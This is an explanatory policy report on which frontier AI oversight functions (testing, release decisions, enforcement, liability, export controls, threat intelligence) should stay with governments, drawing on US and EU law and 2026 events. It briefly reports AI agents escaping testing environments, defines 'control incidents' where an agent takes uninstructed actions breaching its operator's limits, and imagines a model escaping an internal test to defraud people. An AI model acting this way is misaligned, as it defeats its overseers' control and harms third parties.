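# Which AI governance functions must remain with governments: liability, export controls, domestic deployment rules and classified threat intelligence

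## Who oversees frontier AI, and what the work consists of

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Oversight of frontier AI is everything that these developers, governments and outside specialists do to keep the models from causing serious harm and to remedy any harm that occurs.

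Older industries have settled who does which part of this work. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press article, describes how a US federal agency crash-tests vehicles with dummies inside, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and courts hear the claims of people who are hurt in them. Frontier AI has no settled division of work like this. Under President Biden, the leading developers promised to share details of their models with a new unit of the Commerce Department. In September 2026, President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, the White House Accord, and the Associated Press found that his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

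AI oversight is easier to follow as a set of functions, or distinct tasks that could go to different bodies, though arguments about it often treat it as a single job for either the state or the industry. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) breaks down five American proposals in a similar way, by why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. Its tables show that a proposal rarely gives everything to one side. OpenAI's 2023 approach to frontier risk left most tasks with its own teams, but it brought in outside red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) and shared deployment decisions with Microsoft through a joint board. AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups distrusted the industry and wanted Congress and federal agencies to make and enforce the rules, but they gave the continuing audits to independent third parties with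 full access to data.

### The functions in one model release

If a frontier developer trains a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, a bank could use it to repair its systems, and a criminal could use it to break into them.

Someone first has to set the threshold that determines whether special rules cover this model and its developer. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A threshold set too high would leave out the new model, while one set too low would put the same paperwork on a small company whose product can do far less.

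If the model is covered, its testers need a standard. The concern that a model might help people break into computer networks is too vague to test on its own. A standard turns it into a procedure by specifying which attacks to attempt, on what kind of simulated network, with how much human help, and what result counts as a failure. When a government or an authorised body runs that procedure before the developer offers the model to the public, it is usually called pre-release review. The mistakes testers catch depend largely on what they can see. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction), gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the booking was correct, so they missed any serious mistake the agent made on the way.

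Certification follows testing: a certifier reviews the test measurements and vouches to customers, insurers or regulators that the model or its developer meets the standard. The next step is to decide whether and how to release the model. The developer of the flaw-finding model might sell it to everyone, offer it only to vetted security firms, or keep it in-house. The developer might also make it an open-weight model by publishing the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Publishing them is close to irreversible because nobody can recall the copies.

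The remaining functions, enforcement and compensation, begin when something goes wrong. If the developer skipped a required test or lied about the result, enforcement means investigating, demanding documents and imposing a penalty. If a customer's agent uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, compensation means settling who owes the hospital for its losses, and the legal duty to pay is called liability.

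Detecting and responding to threats is continuous work. A foreign intelligence service may try to steal the model, a criminal gang may try to misuse it, and the model itself may act outside its task. In October 2026 three US agencies defined this last threat, which they call a control incident, as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, as the National Law Review explained in *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Unlike an ordinary cyberattack, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates in the AI system itself.

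These functions depend on one another. A test that finds a model dangerous has no effect if the developer can ignore the result and no one else can stop the sale. An order to withdraw a model is hard to defend if nobody has tested the model. Moving one function to a new body can therefore weaken another that stays where it was.

### Governments, private bodies and international bodies

National governments can carry out any of these functions if they have the legal authority and the staff. This report groups the European Union with them because its rules bind companies directly.

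Private bodies include the developers themselves, non-profit evaluators such as METR, auditors, insurers and industry associations. Reformers often propose two more kinds. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a supervising agency, a government body that can approve, change or veto the rules. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to check whether a developer or a system meets specified safety outcomes.

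Some international bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, were set up by agreements between states. Others, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), bring together national standards bodies and publish standards that companies may choose to follow.

The table sets out who was doing what in late 2026.

| Function | National governments | Private bodies | International bodies |
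|---|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | The EU, in the AI Act; some US states | Developers, in their own safety policies | None |
| Write standards | CAISI, the NSA and CISA (voluntary practices); the White House (an unpublished testing framework); the EU AI Office | Developers and industry groups | ISO, for management practices |
| Test | CAISI and the UK AISI, by agreement with developers | Developers; evaluators such as METR | None of their own; national institutes have tested jointly |
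| Certify | No general certificate for frontier models | Auditors whom the Accord's signatories have agreed to hire | None |
| Decide on release | Washington, in two improvised cases; the EU AI Office can require a withdrawal | Developers, in the ordinary case | None |
| Enforce | Federal Trade Commission, Justice and Commerce Departments, US states, EU AI Office | Developers, against customers who break their terms of use | None |
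| Compensate harm | Courts | Developers and insurers | None |
| Detect and answer threats | NSA, CISA and other security agencies | Developers' own security teams | None; governments pass warnings to one another |

The international column is nearly empty. The EU ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty in May 2026 (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), but the treaty places its duties on the states that join it and sets up no body to test models. The certification row is almost as empty. It lists auditors that the companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

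Government oversight of frontier AI is less developed than it looks, at least in the United States. On 3 August 2026, the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had disclosed neither the framework nor the measures that testers would use. CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), found that the framework was still unpublished in September, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model has met its standard.

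### The public bodies and their powers

The main US testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order requires federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Gulf News reported in *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older abbreviation is more familiar.

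CAISI works by agreement with developers and cannot order them to hand over a model or hold one back. NIST describes it in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. In 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). NIST records that it has also evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

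Its remit also includes both checking the industry and promoting it. NIST (2026) presented five focus areas in March. Two concern the security of American AI, and the other three are adoption at home, adoption of American AI abroad, and tracking the competition with China.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director, the Associated Press (AP) reported. It has stopped publishing its evaluations of particular systems, although it still issues general guidance. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure will shape CAISI's findings, while others expect that closeness to the president could bring it more money and attention.

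The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. This gives it classified information, which the law restricts to people with a security clearance and a need to know, that it can use to compare what a model does with what foreign spies are attempting. Its Super Intelligence Security Center worked with CAISI and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, on a document that defines control incidents and sets out ten practices for handling them, from cutting off a misbehaving agent to reporting the event. All ten are voluntary, as the National Law Review noted. In June 2026, President Trump widened the security agencies' assignment by directing them to protect frontier models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to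 move faster on AI* (2026).

Another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has stronger powers. It administers export controls, which are legally binding rules that require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology may go to a foreign country or person. In November 2026, the department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List of restricted foreign buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

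The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on social media on 4 October 2026 and which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) lists three other officials: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group answers to the president and his chief of staff.

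No act of Congress gives the Force any powers, and Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it has no budget. It adopted its charter on 15 October. It has 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology, and it has asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The first meeting did not take up new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system through which developers report breaches, hacks and similar events, and the leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate late reports, according to Stan.

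The Force cannot itself punish a company that reports late, but its members may be able to through the offices they already hold. Ferguson's FTC, for example, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. The Justice Department has its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to act as the department's point of contact with Clayton's group, according to *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* in the National Law Review.

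Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. It has more money than CAISI, but like CAISI it relies on developers to give it access to their models and has no legal power to block a release. The two institutes have jointly tested a model before its release, according to NIST. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a full regulator. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

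### What is in dispute

In 2026 large developers, US officials and many researchers proposed moving standards and testing, wholly or partly, out of government agencies. The heads of three rival companies published plans within five weeks, and Axios, in *Behind the Curtain*, compared the plans by the institution each took as its model. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a US-led international forum, like the IAEA, that would certify countries and companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from its first day.

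All three plans would have outsiders test frontier models before they are released to the public. They differ on whether the government alone should make the final decision. Critics of all three argued that rules written for safety end up protecting the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through certification, while start-ups do not.

The US government has overseen frontier AI without a settled procedure. It intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first with an order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios called the result "improvised regulation". Congress may yet establish a procedure. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to widen incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to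 build new models, according to Lau and colleagues.

Few people in this debate want government to do everything, so the question is which functions it must perform itself, which it may delegate while keeping the power to overrule, and which don't need it. Four areas are most often said to need the state. Liability covers compensation. Domestic rules on building and releasing AI cover the threshold, the release decision and enforcement. Security work that relies on classified intelligence is part of threat detection. Export controls are a special kind of release decision, because they determine who abroad may have a chip or a model, regardless of what its developer wants.

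## What makes a function a government's own: law, force, secrecy and accountability

The phrase "must remain with governments" can mean three things, and an argument for one does not establish the other two. It can mean that the law forbids others to perform a function, or that only a state has the power or information the work requires. It can also mean that others should not perform the function, because people exposed to a danger should be able to hold to account whoever accepts that danger on their behalf.

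The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation, investigates and fines people who break doping rules in American horse racing. It is able to do this work, but a federal appeals court has ruled that the Constitution requires more government control over it. In threat detection, private firms are often limited by lack of access to information rather than by law. A security firm may legally investigate whether a foreign intelligence service is after a frontier model, but it cannot read the messages that the NSA intercepts. An American developer ordinarily has both the legal right and the means to release a model. Critics say it should not make that decision alone, because a criminal who misuses the model will harm people who never agreed to the risk.

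The three claims also call for different remedies. Congress can fix a legal defect by placing an agency above the private body. The government can fix a lack of information by sharing it. For example, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Neither remedy addresses the objection that a company should not decide how much danger the public faces, however well informed it is.

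### The legal limits in the United States

The private nondelegation doctrine is the US constitutional rule that private bodies may not exercise government power without a government agency's control. It began with a dispute over a 1930s statute that set coal miners' minimum wages and maximum hours according to agreements that the largest producers would negotiate with mine workers. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), calling it delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because it let some businesses regulate their competitors. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that the Court found a violation of the smaller producers' Fifth Amendment right to due process.

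Congress amended the act, and in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) the Court upheld part of the new version. Boards of producers could propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Because the boards worked under the commission's authority, the Court found no improper delegation.

The government's control can be light. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court considered a private non-profit company that estimates how much money a telecommunications subsidy fund needs. The Federal Communications Commission appoints the company's board, approves its budget and sets the final charge to carriers. Challengers complained that the commission rubber-stamped the company's work. The Court answered that the company's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, and that this was enough "regardless of how freely given".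 An AI standards body could therefore draft every technical rule, as long as an agency adopted them. The doctrine guarantees that the agency can refuse a rule, but it does not ensure that the agency has the staff to evaluate one.

Some courts have indicated that the supervising agency must also be able to change the private body's rules, according to Thomas (2026), *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, which argues for a self-regulatory organization for frontier developers. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took that view of the horse-racing law in 2022. Within weeks, Congress let the FTC, which supervises the racing authority, change the authority's rules in response.

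Courts disagree more sharply about enforcement. The racing authority can open an investigation, impose a fine and sue in federal court without first asking the FTC. The Fifth Circuit struck down these powers in 2024, and the Supreme Court put that ruling on hold that October, as Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* records. In 2025 the Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider the case in light of *Consumers' Research*. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit concluded that the newer case made no difference and reissued its decision. The FTC can reverse a penalty after a hearing, but the judges thought this review came too late. A penalty normally takes effect at once, and an accused person may settle before the FTC sees the case.

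The Sixth Circuit upheld the same law against a challenge by Oklahoma, West Virginia and Louisiana, Courthouse News reported. The court relied on the fact that an administrative judge, and possibly the FTC, can review each sanction. It added that the FTC could write a rule requiring the authority to get permission before enforcing anything. Parties from both cases have asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter, as has the federal government, which is defending the racing law. These requests were still pending on 8 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

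FINRA has faced a similar challenge. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission could review the expulsion. The ruling was preliminary, and the court did not decide whether the rest of FINRA's enforcement is constitutional. An AI body built on the same pattern could probably propose rules lawfully, but its authority to punish anyone would be uncertain.

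Congress cannot avoid these problems just by calling a body private or public. The Supreme Court has twice treated Amtrak, the passenger railway, as part of the government. In the first case, in 1995, it reasoned that the government had created Amtrak for public purposes and kept the power to appoint most of its directors. An AI standards body under equally tight control might also count as public, and the First Amendment would then limit what it could do to developers.

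The Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998 draws a second line, between federal employees and contractors. It makes agencies list work that private firms could do for them. The list leaves out "inherently governmental" functions, which the Act defines as those "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform them. These include using discretion in applying government authority, making value judgments for the government, and executing the law in ways that significantly affect someone's life, liberty or property. The definition excludes gathering information and giving advice. A contractor could run every test on a model for CAISI and recommend what to do about the results, but an official would have to decide. The Act covers only how agencies divide their own work, so it would not stop Congress from creating an SRO.

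### The legal limits in the European Union

European law has a comparable rule, also from heavy industry. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, left the running of a scrap-metal subsidy scheme to two private bodies in Brussels. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the payments required under the scheme. The Court of Justice ruled in 1958 that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks that it could supervise, but not wide discretion, because the treaty had made the High Authority itself responsible for policy. The Court applied this rule, known as the Meroni doctrine, less strictly in 2014, when it let the EU's securities regulator ban short selling (bets that a price will fall) in emergencies because legislation spelled out the conditions.

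The decision in *Consumers' Research* depended on who had final authority, whereas *Meroni* was about how much discretion could be delegated. Under *Meroni*, the European Commission could ask a private laboratory to measure how often a model breaks into a test network with less legal risk than if it asked the laboratory to decide what rate is too high.

EU law also limits which public authority may act. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". The Commission can regulate AI models on the European market, but it has no authority over a member state's intelligence service. The AI Act therefore exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. But in a 2020 case that the campaign group Privacy International brought against Britain, the EU's Court of Justice held that a security purpose did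 not by itself exempt a surveillance measure from EU law.

### Four tests

These rules, together with some practical facts about what states can do, suggest four tests for any task in AI oversight.

The first is coercion, which means forcing someone to comply when they refuse. A private body can expel a member or withdraw a certificate, but it cannot send officers to seize a company's servers. It can compel payment of a fine only through a contract or law that courts will enforce.

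The second is territorial jurisdiction, or authority over everyone in a place, including those who never agreed to the rules. Thomas gives the example of foreign open-weight models. A developer abroad that gives its model away has no reason to comply with an American standard, so Thomas would let companies in the United States deploy only models on an official register. An industry body could help test those models, but only a legislature could impose that limit on companies that never joined the body.

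The third test is whether the task needs information that a government keeps secret. The fourth is whether the task involves choosing how much risk the public should bear. Measurement cannot settle that choice, because it requires weighing benefits to some people against dangers to others. For the same reason, Thomas would have the supervising agency, not the SRO, decide which developers the rules cover. Established companies would gain from drawing the boundary to suit themselves.

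If part of a task meets any of these tests, a government needs to perform that part or keep the final say over it. The table applies the tests to four functions.

| Function | Coercion | Territorial jurisdiction | Secret information | Choice about public risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write standards | Only to make them binding | Only to bind non-members | Sometimes, to know which attacks to test for | Yes, in setting the pass mark |
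| Test models | Only if a developer refuses access | Only if the developer never agreed to testing | For some cyber and biological tests | Little, once the standard is fixed |
| Decide on release | To block a release, but not to hold back one's own model | To keep a blocked model off the market | Sometimes | Yes |
| Impose penalties | Yes, beyond what members have agreed to | Yes, against non-members | Rarely | Some, in deciding how severe to be |

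Most rows contain both kinds of answer because each function consists of smaller tasks. For example, engineers at a private body can write the test for a model that is good at finding software flaws. They can design the simulated network, choose the attacks and work out how many runs give a reliable result. Suppose the model breaks into three networks out of ten. The engineers can report that number with confidence, but they need more than technical expertise to judge whether three is acceptable. Someone has to weigh the benefit to banks that would use the model to repair their systems against the harm to hospitals that criminals would use it to attack. If the private body writes "no more than two in ten" into its standard, it has made that choice too, and an agency that approves the standard without noticing has allowed it to do so.

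Only some AI testing requires the government's involvement. A laboratory can test a model without public authority if the developer provides it willingly. If the developer refuses, the laboratory needs a legislature to require access, and if the test depends on knowing how a foreign military breaks into networks, it needs an intelligence agency's help. Private staff can work with secret information, but the government decides who gets clearance.

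Penalties are the hardest function to divide between a government and a private body. A private body can inspect a developer, gather evidence and recommend a fine, but courts in the horse racing dispute disagree about how much further it may go before an agency steps in. The Fifth Circuit would put the agency in charge from the investigation onwards, while the Sixth Circuit accepts agency review after the sanction. Thomas proposes dividing penalties by severity, so that the SRO would order extra testing or stricter monitoring and its supervising agency would concentrate on large fines and on suspending models already in use. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning casts doubt even on the SRO's lighter penalties, because it extends to the power to investigate.

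### A government with too little skill and interests of its own

Even where these tests show that a government's powers are necessary, the government may not use them well. Opponents of public control have two good reasons to doubt that it will.

One argument for using outsiders is their technical skill, which is expensive to hire. Thomas puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. At that price, CAISI's whole annual budget would hire ten of them and leave nothing for computers. Thomas writes that Congress could in theory let an agency pay such salaries, but in practice it does not. This is a strong argument for having outsiders draft standards and run tests, the work that takes the most technical skill, but a weaker one for letting them make the final decision, because an official can take expert advice and still decide.

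Government self-interest is the more serious worry. The US government buys AI from the companies it would oversee, and in 2026 its dispute with one of them, Anthropic, went to two courts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Their contracts ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate what they sell. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide the model. Anthropic refused.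 On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

Both sides accepted that military decisions belong to the government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said so publicly the day before the ban. They disagreed about whether a supplier may refuse certain uses of its product, and what the government may do to it in return. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves the armed forces unsure what they can rely on. That is a sound reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using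 Claude for its civilian customers.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government had given up its main claim, that Anthropic kept a back door into its deployed models. She held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, that Anthropic had been entitled to a hearing first, and that it did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. She said the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers.

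The Pentagon had issued a second designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and on 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The majority said the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

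The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions, because it was reading a different statute, but the two courts disagreed about the facts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the D.C. Circuit traced the designation to the failed contract talks and saw no causal link to Anthropic's speech. The law firm, which criticizes the ruling, asks whether the same reasoning would cover a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection.

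The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

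One official, Emil Michael, negotiated with Amodei as a customer and wrote a memorandum justifying the designation. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he is now vice chair of the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. He is also building the system through which developers will report breaches to the task force. A company that has seen what happened to Anthropic may hesitate to report a breach to him.

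Moving AI oversight to a private body would not have helped much, because the Pentagon would still have been Anthropic's customer and would still have controlled its own purchasing. In San Francisco, it was restrained by a statute with a definition, a right to be heard and a judge who could examine the record. The Cato Institute wants similar limits on government power over AI in general. It complains that the executive can pull a model from the market without published criteria or reasons, which leaves the company with nothing to challenge in court. Cato cites the export controls the administration placed on a leading developer earlier in 2026, and reports that Michael expects to use them again against a company that does not "cooperate".

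The D.C. Circuit's decision shows that such limits depend heavily on their wording and on judges' willingness to enforce them. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer that relied on the courts alone would have weak protection when a government is most likely to claim urgency.

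### Independent agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For 91 years Congress could also limit a president's influence over a regulator by making it a commission whose members the president could remove only for specific reasons, such as neglect of duty. President Trump tested this limit in March 2025 by firing Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the FTC, without giving such a reason, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) recounts. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners. In a passage quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power", so the president must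 control it.

The Federal Reserve kept its independence in a separate decision the same day, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). Most other regulators did not keep theirs. Texas Standard lists the Consumer Product Safety Commission among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt.

This means a change of party can immediately change who regulates AI. The president can fire the FTC's chairman over the outcome of the agency's AI investigations, and could do the same to the head of the new agency that Amodei wants. The democratic argument for this arrangement is that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, which makes public decisions about risk more accountable at elections. It also makes those decisions less stable between elections.

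Thomas concludes that independence now has to come from the private side. His SRO would have a non-profit board with a majority of members from outside the industry. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The supervising agency would still approve every rule, as the private nondelegation doctrine requires, but Thomas would limit the subjects on which it could rewrite them and require it to give reasons that a court could review. This design would be a real but limited check on a partisan agency, because the doctrine lets a private board exercise public power only while it remains subordinate to that agency, and the agency now answers to the president.

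## Liability: who can create, limit and enforce claims for harm

An injured person can sue a company without waiting for a regulator, so a claim can go ahead even if the responsible agency has no staff or the president has just dismissed its leaders. Most such claims rely on tort law, which makes people compensate others for harm caused by their wrongful acts. The prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) describes tort liability as America's default mechanism for governing frontier AI development, but he wants to replace part of it.

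State judges and legislatures make most US tort law. Congress can override it through preemption, but until then each state can decide who pays for harm from AI.

### The steps of a claim

If a criminal uses a frontier model to break into a hospital's computers and the hospital sues the model's developer, the hospital must first show that the developer owed it a duty of care. California law makes people responsible for injuries to others caused by their lack of ordinary care, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains, but courts are more cautious when a criminal's decision comes between the defendant and the victim. Only a court or a legislature can settle whether the duty exists. A developer and its customers can divide losses between themselves by contract, but the hospital never signed that contract. In its comments on a California policy report,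 *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, supports wide freedom to allocate liability by contract, except for harm to third parties.

The hospital then has to prove a breach or a defect. In a negligence claim, it must show that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have. In a product liability claim, it must show that the model was defective, and under the strictest version of this rule the developer's care is irrelevant. Negligence is often hard to prove for a new technology. An essay in Noema that argues for stronger AI liability points out that developers are generally liable only if they skipped a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. Few precautions in frontier AI are well established.

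Private standards matter most at this step. If an industry body has published a test for models that can find software flaws, the hospital can point out that the developer never ran it, or the developer can point out that its model passed. Neither fact decides the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs at the time had none. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution, so courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

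Next, the hospital has to connect the breach to its loss. It needs the developer's logs to see what the criminal asked for and what the model did, and if the developer refuses, only a court can order it to hand them over. Private experts can analyse the logs. The developer may reply that the criminal would have succeeded with a rival's model. In California, however, it cannot argue that the model caused the harm autonomously, because AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026, bars defendants from making that argument (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025).

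The court then decides the amount of damages, within any limits the legislature has set. The hospital might claim the cost of restoring its systems and the income lost from cancelled operations. Many US courts do not compensate negligence victims for financial losses that come without physical injury or property damage. This rule could defeat much of a claim over a computer break-in.

If the hospital wins, the court issues a judgment, and court officers can seize the developer's money and property if it doesn't pay. An arbitrator can replace the judge only if both sides agree. Ball notes that the vast majority of tort cases end earlier, in dismissal or settlement. A settlement is a private bargain, but its amount depends on what a court would probably have awarded.

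Private parties therefore provide much of the evidence, reach most of the settlements and, through insurers, pay much of the money. The state still has to carry out the steps that need coercion. Private parties also cannot take away the hospital's right to sue, so Ball's proposal depends on a legislature to do it.

### Ball's safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal rule that shields a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. Under Ball's plan, a legislature would set up a government commission to license private bodies that write safety and security standards for AI developers. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would certify it and audit it once a year. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over harm that other people caused by misusing its models.

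The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would leave civil rights, consumer protection and other statutes in place. It also would not cover a developer's own use of a model, so if a model escaped from an internal test and began defrauding people, the victims could still sue. The private body could withdraw a developer's protection for breaking the standards. The commission could revoke the licence of a negligent private body, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection. Ball intends this to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body.

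Under this plan, the hospital would lose its claim against a certified developer unless it could prove at least gross negligence. It could still sue the criminal, who might be abroad, unknown or penniless.

Ball mainly argues that AI resembles electricity or the telephone network. The victim of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, because a technology with so many uses also has countless misuses, and no company could pay for them all. Tort law usually holds companies liable for harm they could reasonably foresee. Ball argues that almost any human act involves intelligence, so it is hard to say which misuses the developer of an intelligent machine could not have foreseen. He adds that victims tend to sue the richest company available rather than the most blameworthy one, and that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first AI safety standards, in whatever order the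 cases arrived.

He also doubts that tort law compensates people well. He cites estimates that only about half the money awarded in tort litigation reaches victims, while the rest goes to lawyers and administration. A federal programme for compensating vaccine injuries delivers about 85 per cent to victims. The comparison supports a different way of paying victims more than it supports Ball's plan, which would remove people's claims without creating a fund to replace them.

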